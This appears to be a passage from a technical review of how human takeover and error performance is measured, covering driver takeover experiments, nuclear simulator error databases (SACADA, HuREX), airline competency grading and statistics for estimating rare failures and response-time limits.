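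Testing several time budgets is a better way to find how much time drivers need. The team randomly assigns drivers to different budgets and counts how many in each group avoid the harm. The shortest budget with which nearly everyone succeeds is a better measure of what people can do than an average takeover time recorded with one generous budget.

### A fast first input and a slow recovery

A driver can record a short takeover time and still crash. In an earlier experiment that Gruden and colleagues mention, some drivers pressed the brake pedal, which counted as taking over, but did nothing else to prevent the collision.

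In their 2024 study, Gruden and colleagues examined what happens after the first input. They combined two experiments at the University of Ljubljana, with 30 and 28 drivers in the same moving-base simulator. The car drove itself through a town while the drivers played a number puzzle on a phone. They were prompted to take over four times per trip, for pedestrian crossings, a complicated junction, a school area and parking. A tone sounded and a countdown appeared five seconds before the automation was due to stop, though in some cases the countdown appeared earlier. The drivers took over 704 times in all.

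The researchers divided the period after each takeover into short windows, one starting every two seconds. They called a measure stable from a given window if its values showed no statistically significant difference between that window and any later one, up to the window that started 12 seconds after the takeover.

By this criterion, drivers' glances away from the road settled after about 2 seconds, their pupil size after 6, their steering after 8, and their speed after 8 to 10. Heart rate took at least 10 seconds, and skin conductance, which rises with sweating and indicates arousal, had not settled when the observation ended. A driver whose eyes are back on the road may thus need several more seconds to steer steadily, and may still be tense when the next problem arises.

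The exact times at which measures settle are less certain than the order in which they do. A measure counts as stable when the test finds no significant difference, so scarce data can make a measure look stable when it isn't. Braking, for example, showed no significant changes with two-second windows, probably because only about a tenth of the takeovers supplied usable data. A measure that settles at 10 seconds has also passed only one comparison, with the window at 12. The averages cover all drivers, so they can level off while some drivers are still weaving.

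Some of the steering was also necessary, since drivers have to change lanes when they take over before a junction and turn in when they take over to park. The researchers compared each window with later windows of the same trips, so they could not separate unsteady steering from steering that the road required. A control group driving the same route by hand would have helped.

Other methods give longer times. Kim and colleagues asked drivers to say "stable" when they felt in full control, which took an average of 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds in three experiments. Gruden and colleagues think it reasonable that drivers say so only after the car has been steady for a while. In another experiment they cite, about a quarter of drivers spent more than 10 seconds of every minute outside their lane for over five minutes after taking over.

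Gruden and colleagues conclude that the warning should be at least about as long as the reaction and stabilisation times together, which would rule out the six seconds typical of the studies they reviewed. This cautious rule is too strict for some hazards. In the constructed motorway case, the car was already in the next lane 2.1 seconds before it would have reached the lorry, although it did not become stable until a second after that point. The rule makes more sense when another hazard may follow immediately, such as a bend just beyond the lorry.

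The Delft experiment gives a reason why performance early in a takeover can differ from performance later in it. Fifty-seven drivers took over in nine scenarios in a fixed-base simulator, which combined three densities of traffic with three levels of a memory task. In the memory task, drivers watched a blue box move and pressed a button when its position matched the one they had to remember. The takeover request came seven seconds before the car would have run into a crash ahead, and drivers had to change lanes to avoid it. Liang, Kästle and colleagues recorded when drivers looked at the road, when they pressed the button that restored manual control and when they made their first conscious input. They also recorded the minimum time to collision and the peak steering, acceleration and braking.

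After each takeover, drivers rated their awareness of the situation and their *spare capacity*, meaning how capable they felt minus how demanding the task was. The researchers trained models on these ratings and on eye movements, and compared these models with ones that used only fixed characteristics such as age, experience and driving style.

Awareness mattered most for the quick responses. Adding it to the model cut the typical error in predicting the button press by 9 per cent and the first look at the road by 10 per cent, while spare capacity made no significant difference to either. For the first conscious input, spare capacity cut the error by 12 per cent and awareness by 6 per cent, but awareness made no significant difference once the model included spare capacity. Overall, spare capacity also had more influence than awareness on the quality of the takeover. An alert driver can look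 up and press a button quickly and still be overwhelmed by what comes next, so evaluators should not use the button press to judge the rest of the takeover.

However, drivers gave the ratings after the takeover, and a driver who has just handled one badly will probably report having felt less capable. Part of the link between spare capacity and performance may therefore come from performance affecting the ratings. Asking drivers whether they had enough time has a similar weakness. Every driver had seven seconds, yet the models predicted the answers about as well from fixed characteristics alone as they did with awareness and spare capacity added.

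The researchers also discarded 16 of the 513 takeovers because the driver either took control before the request or forgot to press the button. Leaving out the runs with a forgotten button makes sense when analyzing button times, but a team running a safety trial would have to count them as failed takeovers.

### Scoring a procedure step by step

Pilots and control room crews often have to work through a written procedure after the first urgent action. An evaluator can use the log to confirm that they finished in time, but also wants to know how close they came to failing. To find out, the evaluator compares their actions with each required step.

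In this hypothetical example, a cooling pump fails in an industrial plant. The crew must get the standby pump delivering coolant within 120 seconds of the alarm and report the failure within 300 seconds.

| Required step | What the crew did | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the flow on both gauges | Read one gauge at 12 s | Omission, not caught |
| 2. Stop pump A | Stopped it at 30 s | Correct |
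| 3. Close valve A | Closed valve C at 41 s; a colleague objected; reopened C and closed A by 58 s | Wrong action, caught by a colleague |
| 4. Open valve B | Opened it at 84 s, after noticing that pump B was running against a closed valve | Wrong order, caught by the operator |
| 5. Start pump B | Started it at 70 s, before step 4 | Part of the same order error |
| 6. Confirm that coolant is flowing | Confirmed at 96 s | Correct |
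| 7. Report the failure | Reported at 340 s | Late by 40 s |

The plant had coolant 24 seconds before the deadline, so the outcome was a success. The step-by-step score shows four errors, only two of which the crew caught. Correcting the wrong valve took 17 seconds and correcting the order took 14. The crew had time for a third correction of similar length, but a fourth would have made them miss the deadline.

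An *omission* is a required step, or part of one, that nobody does. A *wrong action* is something the crew does that the step did not call for. Evaluators need to record the two separately because the remedies differ. A crew that reads only one of two gauges may need a checklist that asks for both readings, while a crew that closes the wrong valve may need clearer labels. Evaluators also need to record delay separately, because a correct step can come too late to help.

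The table also shows why a single percentage is hard to interpret. The crew eventually completed six of the seven steps (86 per cent), but only two were done correctly the first time and on time (29 per cent). That rises to three (43 per cent) if the scorer counts the order error against one step instead of two. Any of these figures is defensible if the scorer chose the rule beforehand. The choice matters even more when evaluators turn such counts into human error probabilities, because that calculation divides the number of errors by the number of opportunities to make them.

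Evaluators should record who caught each error, how, and how long the correction took. A crew whose members often correct their own errors differs from one that relies on a single attentive colleague, who may be busy next time. Evaluators should not credit the crew with a catch if someone outside it helped, for example if an instructor's question prompted the correction. If a safety interlock blocked the wrong action, they should attribute the catch to the equipment. When a confederate plays the colleague, their catches are scripted, so the trial can measure only the errors that participants catch themselves.

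The log doesn't capture some steps, such as reading a second gauge, so the scorer has to rely on video, gaze data or what the crew says. Having two people score the same recordings independently is useful because their disagreements usually point to steps that the scoring rules describe badly.

Strict scoring can also count good judgement as error. An experienced operator might start the report early because a colleague is free, or skip a step that the situation has made pointless. Someone who knows the plant has to decide whether such a deviation was an error, preferably without knowing how the run ended, because a skipped step looks more careless when the crew went on to fail.

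### Predicting a poor takeover from sensors

If a car could predict that its driver would take over badly, it could warn the driver earlier or slow down and stop. Cameras and wearable sensors can already record gaze, heart rate and sweating while the automation is driving, so researchers are testing whether these signals indicate how ready the driver is to take over.

Azimi and colleagues put 38 licensed drivers, with an average age of 28, through six takeovers each in a simulator at Villanova University. The hazard was either a pedestrian who walked into the road or a stopped or crashed vehicle blocking a lane. Before the takeover request, drivers had no other task, held a conversation or did a spoken memory task. The researchers recorded the car's movements and the drivers' heart rhythm and skin conductance at the wrist, and used infrared light on the forehead to track blood oxygen in the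 front of the brain.

The time from drivers' first control input until they had dealt with the hazard depended mainly on the type of hazard. With no other task, drivers took about 15.1 seconds to deal with the pedestrian and about 6.5 seconds less to deal with the stationary vehicle. Neither the conversation nor the memory task changed this time significantly.

Even the effect of the hazard is uncertain, because drivers always met the pedestrian first and had therefore practised before they met the stationary vehicle. The 129-study analysis found that previous exposure shortens takeover times, and it could plausibly shorten the manoeuvre too. Azimi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that the hazards also differed in urgency, predictability and the time available.

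The body signals were harder to interpret. Drivers rated the takeover as less mentally demanding after the memory task than after no task, and they had fewer bursts of skin conductance, about two compared with five. Azimi and colleagues suggest that merely watching the automation may itself be a strain, and that a light, structured task might keep drivers in a steadier state.

These data only weakly support that idea. The number of bursts per minute hardly differed (2.7 with the memory task and 3.3 without), so there may have been more bursts without the task only because those periods lasted longer. The researchers point out that drivers may also have neglected the memory task and watched the road.

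The researchers fitted statistical models to the data from all usable participants to see whether hazards and tasks shifted each measure on average. They did not test whether the signals can predict a poor takeover, since they did not build a predictor from one group of drivers' signals and try it on other drivers. The car's log also recorded only one sample a second, which is too coarse for a fine-grained prediction of reaction time. Other teams have trained predictive models, and this experiment is not evidence against them.

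Liang, Kästle and colleagues tested the Delft models' predictions by *cross-validation*, in which a model is fitted to part of the data and tested on the rest. This measures accuracy for new drivers only if all the takeovers by one person stay on the same side of the split. The researchers describe ten-fold cross-validation, repeated 100 times, but do not mention keeping each driver's takeovers together. If the split was random, a driver with eight takeovers would usually have had some in each part, and data on that driver's habits could have improved the predictions. Even the best model had a typical error of about 1.1 seconds for the first conscious input, which is large when the whole time budget is seven seconds. A car could not use the drivers' ratings, because drivers gave them afterwards.

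A convincing test would use only signals recorded before the request and would hold out all data from some drivers, and ideally from some types of hazard. The predictions would also have to be more accurate than those of a simple predictor that uses only the hazard. In the Villanova data, the hazard alone would explain much of the difference in manoeuvre times. A real car may not have that information, because it might request a takeover when it fails to recognise what is ahead.

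Missing data would also need to count against the predictor. Azimi and colleagues lost the brain recordings of nine of their 38 participants because of a procedural mistake, and four participants' wrist sensors recorded nothing during the relevant part of the session. They also dropped runs in which they could find no first control input. Those runs may be the most important ones for testing a monitor meant to detect drivers who won't respond.

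A predictor that passes these tests could still give too many false warnings. Suppose that 10 takeovers in 100 go badly, and that the predictor flags 8 of those 10 and 18 of the 90 that go well. It classifies 80 per cent of each group correctly, but 18 of its 26 warnings concern drivers who would have managed well. This may be acceptable if a warning only makes the car sound the takeover request a few seconds earlier. But if the car stops on the motorway at every warning, the predictor could create more danger than it removes.

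## Turning routine training sessions into data

A special trial in a full-scope simulator may yield one surprised response per participant. Nuclear plants already run something similar every year, when their licensed crews return to the simulator to practise handling failures they may never face at work. If someone records those sessions consistently, each one adds observations for little work beyond the recording itself.

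The NRC first tried to learn from real events. In its HERA project, specialists analyzed incident reports to identify what the operators did and why. Chang and Franklin (2018) report in *SACADA Data for HEP Estimates* that the project covered about one event a month and had reached about 20 when it stopped in 2011. A more serious problem was that HERA included only events with significant human performance problems. Its data left out the times crews had handled the same situation well, and nobody can calculate an error rate without counting those successes.

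A workshop in August 2010 led the agency to consider simulator training and exams as sources of data. Results from its own licensing exams were confidential until the exam was over, and researchers had no say in what examiners recorded, which left the plants' training sessions. *The SACADA database for human reliability and human performance*, by Chang, Bley and colleagues (2014), describes an agreement with the operator of the South Texas Project nuclear plant to build a system that its training department could use every day. The system had to benefit the department too, because otherwise the department would not have put in the hours.

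### How SACADA records a session

The result was SACADA, short for Scenario Authoring, Characterization, and Debriefing Application. An instructor first writes a scenario with starting conditions, a few malfunctions and the responses expected from the crew, each of which is called a *training objective element*. One scenario has 14 of these elements for a ruptured steam generator tube, a fault that lets radioactive coolant leak into the steam system. They include identifying the leaking generator and later isolating it. Some elements have an explicit pass mark. For example, if the emergency diesel generators lose their cooling water, the crew must stop them by hand before they trip automatically.

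The instructors then do a dry run and code the *context* of each element. They choose the main mental demand (detecting, understanding, deciding, acting, or communicating with people outside the control room) and rate conditions such as workload, time pressure and how well the procedure fits. The coding is the same for every crew, and the instructors normally do it before any crew has trained on the scenario. This order matters because an instructor who had just watched a crew fail would be tempted to rate the workload high.

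In the debrief after the run, the instructors and crew grade each element as excellent, satisfactory, satisfactory with deficiencies, or unsatisfactory. For the two lower grades, they also record the type of error, its cause, whether anyone caught it, how it affected the scenario, and how to prevent a repeat. Each crew's attempt at one element is one data point. A reactor typically has five or six crews who all train on the same scenario, so the tube rupture scenario alone would supply 70 to 84 data points.

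Chang, Franklin and Criscione (2016) report in *Example Use of the SACADA Data to Inform HRA* that by April 2015 the database held 7,042 usable data points, of which 89 (1.3 per cent) were unsatisfactory. They warn against treating this figure as a rate of dangerous errors. In one of their examples, a crew juggling several procedures was slow to switch to the one for an overheating core. The supervisor noticed late, but the delay did not affect control of the plant. In another, a reactor operator left pumps drawing on a storage tank after its level had fallen too far, believing the level would stop dropping, and nobody corrected the mistake. Both got the same grade because training standards are stricter than those of a safety analysis, which typically counts an error only if the plant loses a function.

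### HuREX works from the recordings

The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute built a system called HuREX (Human Reliability data Extraction). After a training session, analysts use the video, the log of every control, the plant readings and the procedures to work out what the crew did. *Considerations for generating meaningful HRA data* (Kim, 2020) defines an error as behaviour that both departed from the procedure and led to a bad consequence, such as operating equipment wrongly or entering the wrong procedure.

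HuREX also divides the work into much smaller units than SACADA. A SACADA element may cover several procedural steps, while HuREX splits the single instruction "Start Pump D" into two *primitive tasks*, one for the supervisor who gives the order and one for the operator who carries it out. The first project collected 10,768 data points from 223 training runs in control rooms with conventional panels. The second collected 44,585 from 168 runs in a computerised control room, or about 265 per run.

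*SACADA and HuREX part 2* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2021), a joint paper by developers of the two systems, compares them. SACADA gains data whenever a plant runs training, but the instructor decides how much an element covers, so two instructors may divide the same job differently. HuREX has detailed rules for this and varies less between analysts, but it needs people who understand both plant operation and human error to go through the recordings.

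In a debrief, the crew can explain what they were thinking, which video doesn't show. Video lets a second analyst check the first one's scoring months later.

### Errors divided by opportunities

The Korean institute keeps its HuREX results in a database called OPERA. In *Estimating HEPs and PSF Effects Using Full-Scope Simulator Data*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2016) calculated human error probabilities (errors divided by opportunities) from the first 223 runs. Some of their counts are below.

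| Task | Opportunities | Omissions | Wrong actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor directs someone to operate a control | 845 | 52 (6.2%) | 16 (2.0%) |
| Operator works a simple control | 667 | 12 (1.8%) | 2 (0.3%) |
| Operator checks the state of an indicator | 2,291 | 2 (0.09%) | 0 |
| Operator compares readings with a graph | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Crew diagnoses a cause without explicit guidance | 31 | 0 | 8 (25.8%) |

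Error counts alone would mislead a training manager, because people have far more chances to make some errors than others. Supervisors gave 16 wrong directions and crews made only 8 wrong diagnoses, but the supervisors had 793 chances to err (a rate of 2.0 per cent) and the crews had 31, so diagnosis went wrong about 13 times as often. The 793 excludes 52 cases in which a supervisor forgot to give a direction, since a direction that was never given cannot be wrong.

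Where crews made no errors, the analysis assumes a third of an error. That gives wrong graph readings a probability of 1.7 per cent and wrong indicator checks one of 0.015 per cent. Graph reading looks over 100 times riskier, although nobody got either task wrong, and the whole difference comes from the number of opportunities. The paper's summary speaks of 18 kinds of probability, while its table covers 19 types of task, most with separate figures for omissions and wrong actions. Of those 37 figures, 16 rest on the assumed third of an error. (How much a zero can tell an analyst is a matter for the next section.)

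The number of omitted directions by supervisors also varies between publications. This paper reports 52 in 845 opportunities (6.2 per cent). Another paper from the same institute, published the same month and also based on 223 runs, reports 36 in 826 (4.4 per cent), and a later review gives 40 in 830 (4.8 per cent). Presumably the analysts were still revising how they classified behaviour, which is reasonable, but anyone who cites one of these figures should note which publication it came from.

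### Adding the context

A crew's error rate depends on the conditions, so analysts try to compare decisions made under similar ones. They can do this in SACADA by filtering the database. Chang, Franklin and Criscione started with 1,990 decisions and kept those based on a procedure (1,282), then those of a familiar kind (959), then those with clear criteria (861). After they also fixed the workload, time pressure and other conditions, 201 decisions were left, none graded unsatisfactory. When they instead selected decisions based on the crew's own knowledge and kept the other conditions the same, one of 115 was graded unsatisfactory.

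This demonstrates the method but provides almost no evidence about procedures. If the single failure had been equally likely to occur in any of the 316 attempts, it would have had a 36 per cent chance of falling in the smaller group. Filtering quickly leaves little data, because SACADA's categories allow between 60,000 and 3 million combinations of conditions for each type of mental demand.

A cruder approach is to count how many conditions were unfavourable. Chang and colleagues expected failures of diagnosis to rise slowly with the count at first, then steeply past a threshold, and then to level off. Crews did badly in 3 of 739 attempts with no unfavourable conditions or only one, and in 12 of 132 with two. But with three they did badly in only 1 of 86, and with four or five, in none of 44. There may be too little data, or crews may take more care when things look difficult. The conditions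 may also differ too much in their effects for counting them to make sense.

The OPERA analysis used *logistic regression*, which estimates how much each condition multiplies the odds of an error (the chance of an error divided by the chance of none). For wrong diagnoses, the starting odds were 0.095, and each component that the crew had to operate multiplied them by 2.37. The predicted probability is then about 9 per cent with no components and 35 per cent with two. These estimates rest on only eight errors, and with fewer the method becomes unreliable. For errors in comparing readings, of which there were five, the estimated effect of having several events at once was to multiply the odds by 1.5 billion. Kim, Park and colleagues recognise that such values are far too high and interpret only the models with at least eight errors.

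### Four estimates of one action

The joint paper used both databases to estimate the probability that a crew fails at one emergency action, *feed and bleed*. If a reactor loses all the water supply to its steam generators, the crew can still remove heat by pumping cold water into the reactor circuit and letting hot coolant out. Three separate analyses of SACADA data gave failure probabilities of 1.9, 3.9 and 6.1 per cent, and the HuREX analysis gave 3.9 per cent.

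Kim and colleagues describe this as a difference of up to a factor of 3.2 and discuss how the plants, control rooms and required actions differed. Those differences are real, but the factor of 3.2 is between two analyses of the same database, both of which divided feed and bleed into the same three elements.

| Analysis of SACADA data | Monitoring | Deciding | Acting | Whole action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
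| Chang, same or similar contexts | 1.3% (2 of 155) | 0.34% (4 of 1,169) | 0.24% (1 of 420) | 1.9% |
| Nelson, identical contexts only | 0.33% | 5.3% | 0.50% | 6.1% |

The last column comes from the other three. The crew succeeds only if every element succeeds, so the analyst multiplies the elements' chances of success and subtracts the result from one. In Chang's case, 1 − (0.987 × 0.9966 × 0.9976) is 0.019. The calculation assumes that a failure in one element does not make a failure in the next more likely.

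A factor of three may be tolerable in a plant's overall risk assessment, but it is awkward for training because the two analyses point to different crew weaknesses. In Chang's analysis, crews are most likely to miss the signal that feed and bleed is needed. In Nelson's, the error probability for deciding is 16 times as high as in Chang's. The analyses differed in how similar a past situation had to be to count. Nelson's also combined the data with a prior estimate of each probability, though it gave that estimate very little weight.

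The agreement between HuREX and the middle SACADA estimate also offers little reassurance. Using HuREX, the analysts added up the figures for the primitive tasks that the action depended on and got 7.8 per cent. They then halved this because a later step in the procedure tells the crew to check the result. The halving followed a conventional rule, since the institute had no data on how often crews recover at such a step.

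### Errors that nobody catches

HuREX has data on errors that crews catch themselves. In *Estimating Recovery Failure Probabilities in Off-normal Situations from Full-Scope Simulator Data*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2016) found 140 unsafe acts in the 223 runs. Crews recovered 47 of them, so the *recovery failure probability* was 66.4 per cent. "Recovery" here means correcting an error, which is narrower than returning the plant to a stable state.

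Colleagues started 32 of the 47 corrections, and the person who had made the error started the other 15. The written procedure was the cue in 23 cases, often because a later step sent someone back to the same equipment. An alarm or indicator was the cue in only five. Corrections took 215 seconds on average, but a few very slow ones raise that average, and the median of the fitted curve is just under a minute.

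Whether crews corrected an error depended on the task. They corrected all three missed checks of alarms and indicators, whose signals stay visible, but only two of eight wrong diagnoses and none of the supervisor's four failures to move to the required step. The numbers are small, but the pattern is plausible because a skipped step leaves nothing on the panel to notice.

The interface also seems to affect how often crews correct their errors. *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024), a review by Idaho National Laboratory for the NRC, compares the conventional control rooms with the computerised one. Crews failed to correct 65 per cent of information-gathering errors in the older rooms and 44 per cent in the new one, perhaps because large shared screens make information easier to reach. For errors in operating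 equipment, the uncorrected share rose from 55 per cent (11 of 20) in the older rooms to 87 per cent (67 of 77) in the new one. The review suggests that having to find the right screen adds work. The scenarios also differed, so the interface may not explain all of the difference.

### Students and simplified simulators

Licensed operators are hard to recruit, and full-scope simulators are hard to modify. Idaho's SHEEP programme (Simplified Human Error Experimental Program) therefore collects data from students on simpler simulators to complement the full-scope data. The 2024 review reports results from 36 licensed operators at Korean plants and 36 nuclear engineering students, each running a simulator alone. The Rancor simulator is a much reduced plant with three windows, while the Compact Nuclear Simulator is closer to a real plant.

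On Rancor, students made errors on 0.94 per cent of tasks and licensed operators on 0.65 per cent. On the more complex simulator, the students' rate was 0.95 per cent, but the operators' was only 0.30 per cent. The operators' experience apparently helped them more when the simulator resembled their plant.

The results for individual tasks show more clearly when students can stand in for operators. Students are good enough for comparing readings, where neither group made an error in more than 1,000 attempts per group on each simulator and full-scope crews made one error in 6,930 attempts. But student data would badly mislead on identifying the overall state of the plant, because students got it wrong 9 times out of 30 and operators made no errors in 30 attempts. Sometimes the simulator is the problem. On Rancor, even licensed operators failed at continuous manual control in 15 of 43 attempts,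 compared with 29 of 556 for crews in the full-scope computerised control room.

Cheaper participants are therefore most useful for tasks that depend on reading a display, and for comparing two designs on the same simulator. A small group of licensed operators should do the same tasks so that the team can measure the difference between the groups. The method cannot provide the figure that may be most useful to a plant, because participants work alone and never direct a colleague. Failing to direct someone to operate a control was among the most common errors in the full-scope data.

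Self-checking is easier to isolate when participants work alone. On the more complex simulator, students corrected none of their 82 errors and operators corrected 3 of 27. On Rancor, students corrected 6 of 68 and operators 12 of 52. One existing method of estimating human error multiplies the error probability by 0.1 to allow for self-review, which assumes that people catch nine errors in ten. Park and colleagues suggest that such multipliers may need adjusting, which seems an understatement. They also infer that peer-checking helps, by comparing these lone participants with crews on full-scope simulators. That comparison can't separate the effect of having colleagues from the effect of the simulator. The 32 corrections that colleagues started in the Korean runs are more direct evidence that peer-checking helps.

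The review also reports a test of automation, in which participants started up the Rancor reactor with the control rods under either automatic or manual control. Errors were 2.65 times as likely on automation-related tasks as on manual ones, and 4.12 times as likely among students, though both results were significant only at the lenient 90 per cent level. Many students set the rods to automatic and then stopped watching the core temperature, which they had to keep below 399°C to prevent the reactor from shutting down.

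The review suggests that expertise may protect against this, because the effect was not significant for licensed operators. But the estimate for them was still 1.68, in the same direction, so the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect. Automatic control also involved fewer tasks, so a higher error rate per task need not mean more errors per start-up. For example, if automation cut a job from ten tasks to four, multiplying the error rate per task by 2.65 would leave the expected number of errors about the same.

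### What airline grades leave out

Airlines that use *evidence-based training* draw on accident, incident and flight data to choose simulator scenarios, instead of repeating a fixed list of manoeuvres at every check. Instructors grade each pilot on broad competencies, including communication, workload management, situation awareness and manual flying, usually on a five-point scale. They base the grades on behaviour they observe, such as whether the pilot shared a plan with the other pilot.

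A grade of 3 has to mean the same thing from different instructors. To work towards this, airlines have instructors grade the same recorded sessions and discuss the differences, and European rules call for a programme to monitor how well instructors agree. A measure of agreement that only compares rankings can miss differences in the grades. Suppose one instructor gives five pilots 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, and another gives the same pilots 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. The rankings are identical, but every grade differs by one. An airline that sends everyone below 3 for extra training would send one pilot based on the first instructor's grades and three based on the second's.

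Competency grades are useful for deciding what a pilot should practise next, but they are poor takeover data because they don't record how many chances the pilot had to intervene or how long the pilot took. A pilot who noticed a false airspeed reading after 15 seconds and one who noticed it after 40 could both get a 3 for situation awareness. To study takeovers using these sessions, an airline would have to keep the simulator log with the grade and note which event the grade refers to.

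### Rehearsal, prompting and honest records

Crews in training have often practised the failure they are given. In the OPERA analysis, the odds that a supervisor omitted an instruction to operate a control were about 25 times lower when the scenario was part of the current training programme. The model's variables were selected from a long list, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but pooling rehearsed and unrehearsed scenarios will probably give a rate that is inaccurate for both.

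Training sessions can also raise error rates. Kim observed that operators were "somewhat negligent" with minor tasks that had no direct influence on plant safety. HuREX counts each minor task separately, so this could inflate its error rates. Either kind of rate may also differ from the rate in real operation.

Instructors prompt trainees to help them learn, but a hint such as "Have you looked at the tank level?" can turn a failure into a recorded success. Suppose that in 100 attempts, 4 fail outright and another 6 succeed only after a hint. If the hints go unrecorded, the error rate appears to be 4 per cent, but it could have been as high as 10 per cent without the hints. Recording each prompt and its time takes the instructor a few seconds and lets the analyst calculate both rates.

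When errors are rare, the overall agreement between two scorers can be misleading. If each marks 2 errors in the same 100 steps but they pick different steps, they agree on 96 per cent of the steps but on none of the errors. A training department that has two people score a sample of sessions should therefore report their agreement on errors separately.

The hardest problem is that an honest record can hurt the people in it. SACADA relies on instructors and crews to enter what went wrong, and managers promptly see how crews performed in the same software. One of its unsatisfactory entries lists "personal attitude" as the main cause of poor coordination, and the crew left no comment on what had happened. The entry doesn't show whether they failed to stop the emergency water injection or mishandled the pressure. Omissions like this are about what one would expect if people think a full account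 will count against them. Plants have their own reasons for caution, and Chang and Franklin say the NRC expected them to be reluctant to share training data with their regulator.

Removing names may not make the records anonymous, because a reactor has only five or six crews with one supervisor in each, and a scenario date and a job title may be enough to identify someone. HuREX records also include ratings of the supervisor's leadership style and of how cooperative the operators were, which few people would want a manager to read. A plant could give each crew a code, so that analysts can tell whether one crew repeated an error or several crews made it, and have someone outside the management line hold the key. It could also keep debrief records out of licensing and disciplinary decisions, and base those decisions on formal exams that crews know will count.

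## Estimating rare failures and slow responses from few trials

The Korean HuREX analysts found no wrong readings in 20 comparisons with a graph and none in almost 2,300 checks of an indicator. Neither result proves that the error never happens, but the second is much stronger evidence that it is rare. Similarly, when every crew in a takeover trial succeeds, evaluators still need to know how high the failure rate could be.

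### What zero failures can show

Suppose that *n* crews each face a failure once, independently of one another, and all of them cope. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives the *one-sided 95 per cent upper limit* on the failure rate:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the true failure rate were above this limit, a trial of this size would have no failures less than one time in 20. The last two columns of the table give the chance that a trial of the same size would reveal a common problem and the chance that it would reveal a rare one.

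| Trials, all successful | Upper limit on failure rate | Chance of seeing a failure if half of crews fail | Chance of seeing a failure if 1 crew in 100 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 88% | 3% |
| 5 | 45% | 97% | 5% |
| 20 | 14% | over 99.9% | 18% |
| 59 | 5% | over 99.9% | 45% |
| 299 | 1% | over 99.9% | 95% |

The upper limit is the highest failure rate that the trials cannot rule out, not an estimate of the actual rate. After three clean runs, it is 63 per cent. For 20 or more clean trials, 3 divided by *n* is close enough to the limit for most purposes.

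The table shows why an aviation certification test with three to five crews can expose a serious design fault but cannot establish that failures are rare. A team should still take a single failure among five crews seriously. If the true failure rate were one crew in 100, the team would have only a 5 per cent chance of seeing any failure, so bad luck is a poor explanation.

HuREX recorded no errors in graph readings or indicator checks. The upper limits on the error rates are 14 per cent for graph readings and 0.13 per cent for indicator checks, so both tasks could have the same true error rate of 0.1 per cent.

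### The "20 of 20" rule in driving

Car manufacturers use the same arithmetic to show that drivers can cope with a fault. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines *controllability* as how likely people are to avoid harm when a function fails. Engineers combine it with the severity of the harm and how often the situation arises to determine how strict the hardware and software safety requirements must be. A good controllability rating can justify less strict requirements because the manufacturer relies on the driver as a backup.

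The European RESPONSE projects produced a voluntary code of practice for manufacturers of driver assistance systems. *Code of Practice ADAS* (2009) includes a test with *naive subjects*, ordinary drivers with no special knowledge of the system, as one way to prove controllability. For controllability class C2, the code's example requires at least 20 valid runs in which the driver controls the situation, as evidence that at least 85 per cent of drivers could do so.

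If exactly 85 per cent of drivers could control the system, the chance of 20 successes in a row would be 0.85²⁰, or about 0.039. Because this is below 5 per cent, 20 successes out of 20 support the claim that at least 85 per cent of drivers can control it, with 95 per cent confidence. But the same result is compatible with a system that more than one driver in ten cannot control. To show 90 per cent controllability with the same confidence, a manufacturer would need 29 successes out of 29, and for 99 per cent it would need 299 out of 299.

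The rule also rejects many reasonably good systems. If 95 per cent of drivers could control a fault, the system would have only a 36 per cent chance of passing. A larger test can allow one failure, since 29 successes among 30 drivers support the same 85 per cent claim, provided the team chose that test in advance.

The chance of passing depends heavily on which runs count as valid. If a team finds a reason to discard one failed run and replaces it with another driver's, a system that 85 per cent of drivers can control has a 15.5 per cent chance of passing, four times as high as without the replacement. As with runs in which a pilot guessed the failure, the team should set its rules for discarding runs beforehand and apply them to successes too.

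L3Pilot's *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (2022) traces its history to this work on driver assistance. For cars that let the driver stop watching the road, the test also has to reproduce that inattention, or 20 successes will be weak evidence of how drivers cope in actual use.

### Why the average is the wrong time limit

A count of successes does not show how close each person came to the deadline. Response times do, but averaging them discards most of that information. In a constructed example, two groups of five drivers have 10 seconds to respond. The first group takes 4, 4, 5, 6 and 6 seconds, and the second takes 2, 2, 3, 4 and 14. Both groups average 5 seconds, but one driver in the second group misses the deadline.

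Nuclear analysts describe the whole spread of response times with a *time-reliability curve*, which gives the probability that a crew has still not responded after a given time. A common version assumes that the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, which produces the long tail of slow responses that many trials show:

*P*(*T* > *t*) = 1 − Φ(ln(*t* / median) / σ)

*T* is the response time, and Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The median is the time by which half of crews have responded, and σ measures the spread around it. If σ is 0.5, about two-thirds of response times fall between 0.6 and 1.65 times the median.

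Suppose the median response time is 4 seconds and crews have 10 seconds to respond. The natural logarithm of 10/4 is 0.916. If σ is 0.5, dividing by σ gives 1.83, and about 3 per cent of responses are late. If σ is 0.8, the result is 1.15, and about 13 per cent are late. Although the median is the same, the second case has almost four times as many late responses. To keep late responses to 1 per cent, designers would have to allow 12.8 seconds in the first case and 25.7 in the second.

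If designers instead set the limit at the average response time, it would be 4.5 seconds in the first case, and 40 per cent of responses would take longer.

### Where the time-reliability curve came from

The curve grew out of work by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US organisation that does research for the power industry. An EPRI speaker at an NRC meeting dated the institute's Human Cognitive Reliability (HCR) method to 1984. EPRI also timed crews in power plant simulators in its Operator Reliability Experiments (ORE), and analysts call the resulting version of the method HCR/ORE.

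The original method required an analyst to classify the crew's behaviour, for example as a practised routine or as reasoning about an unfamiliar problem. *A Comparison of Operator Response Times Predicted by the HCR Model* (1990) compared the method's predictions with operators' response times in a full-scale nuclear simulator. The times agreed with the basic framework, but the results were very sensitive to the analyst's choice of behaviour type. The comparison also cast doubt on the proposed ways of estimating the median response time.

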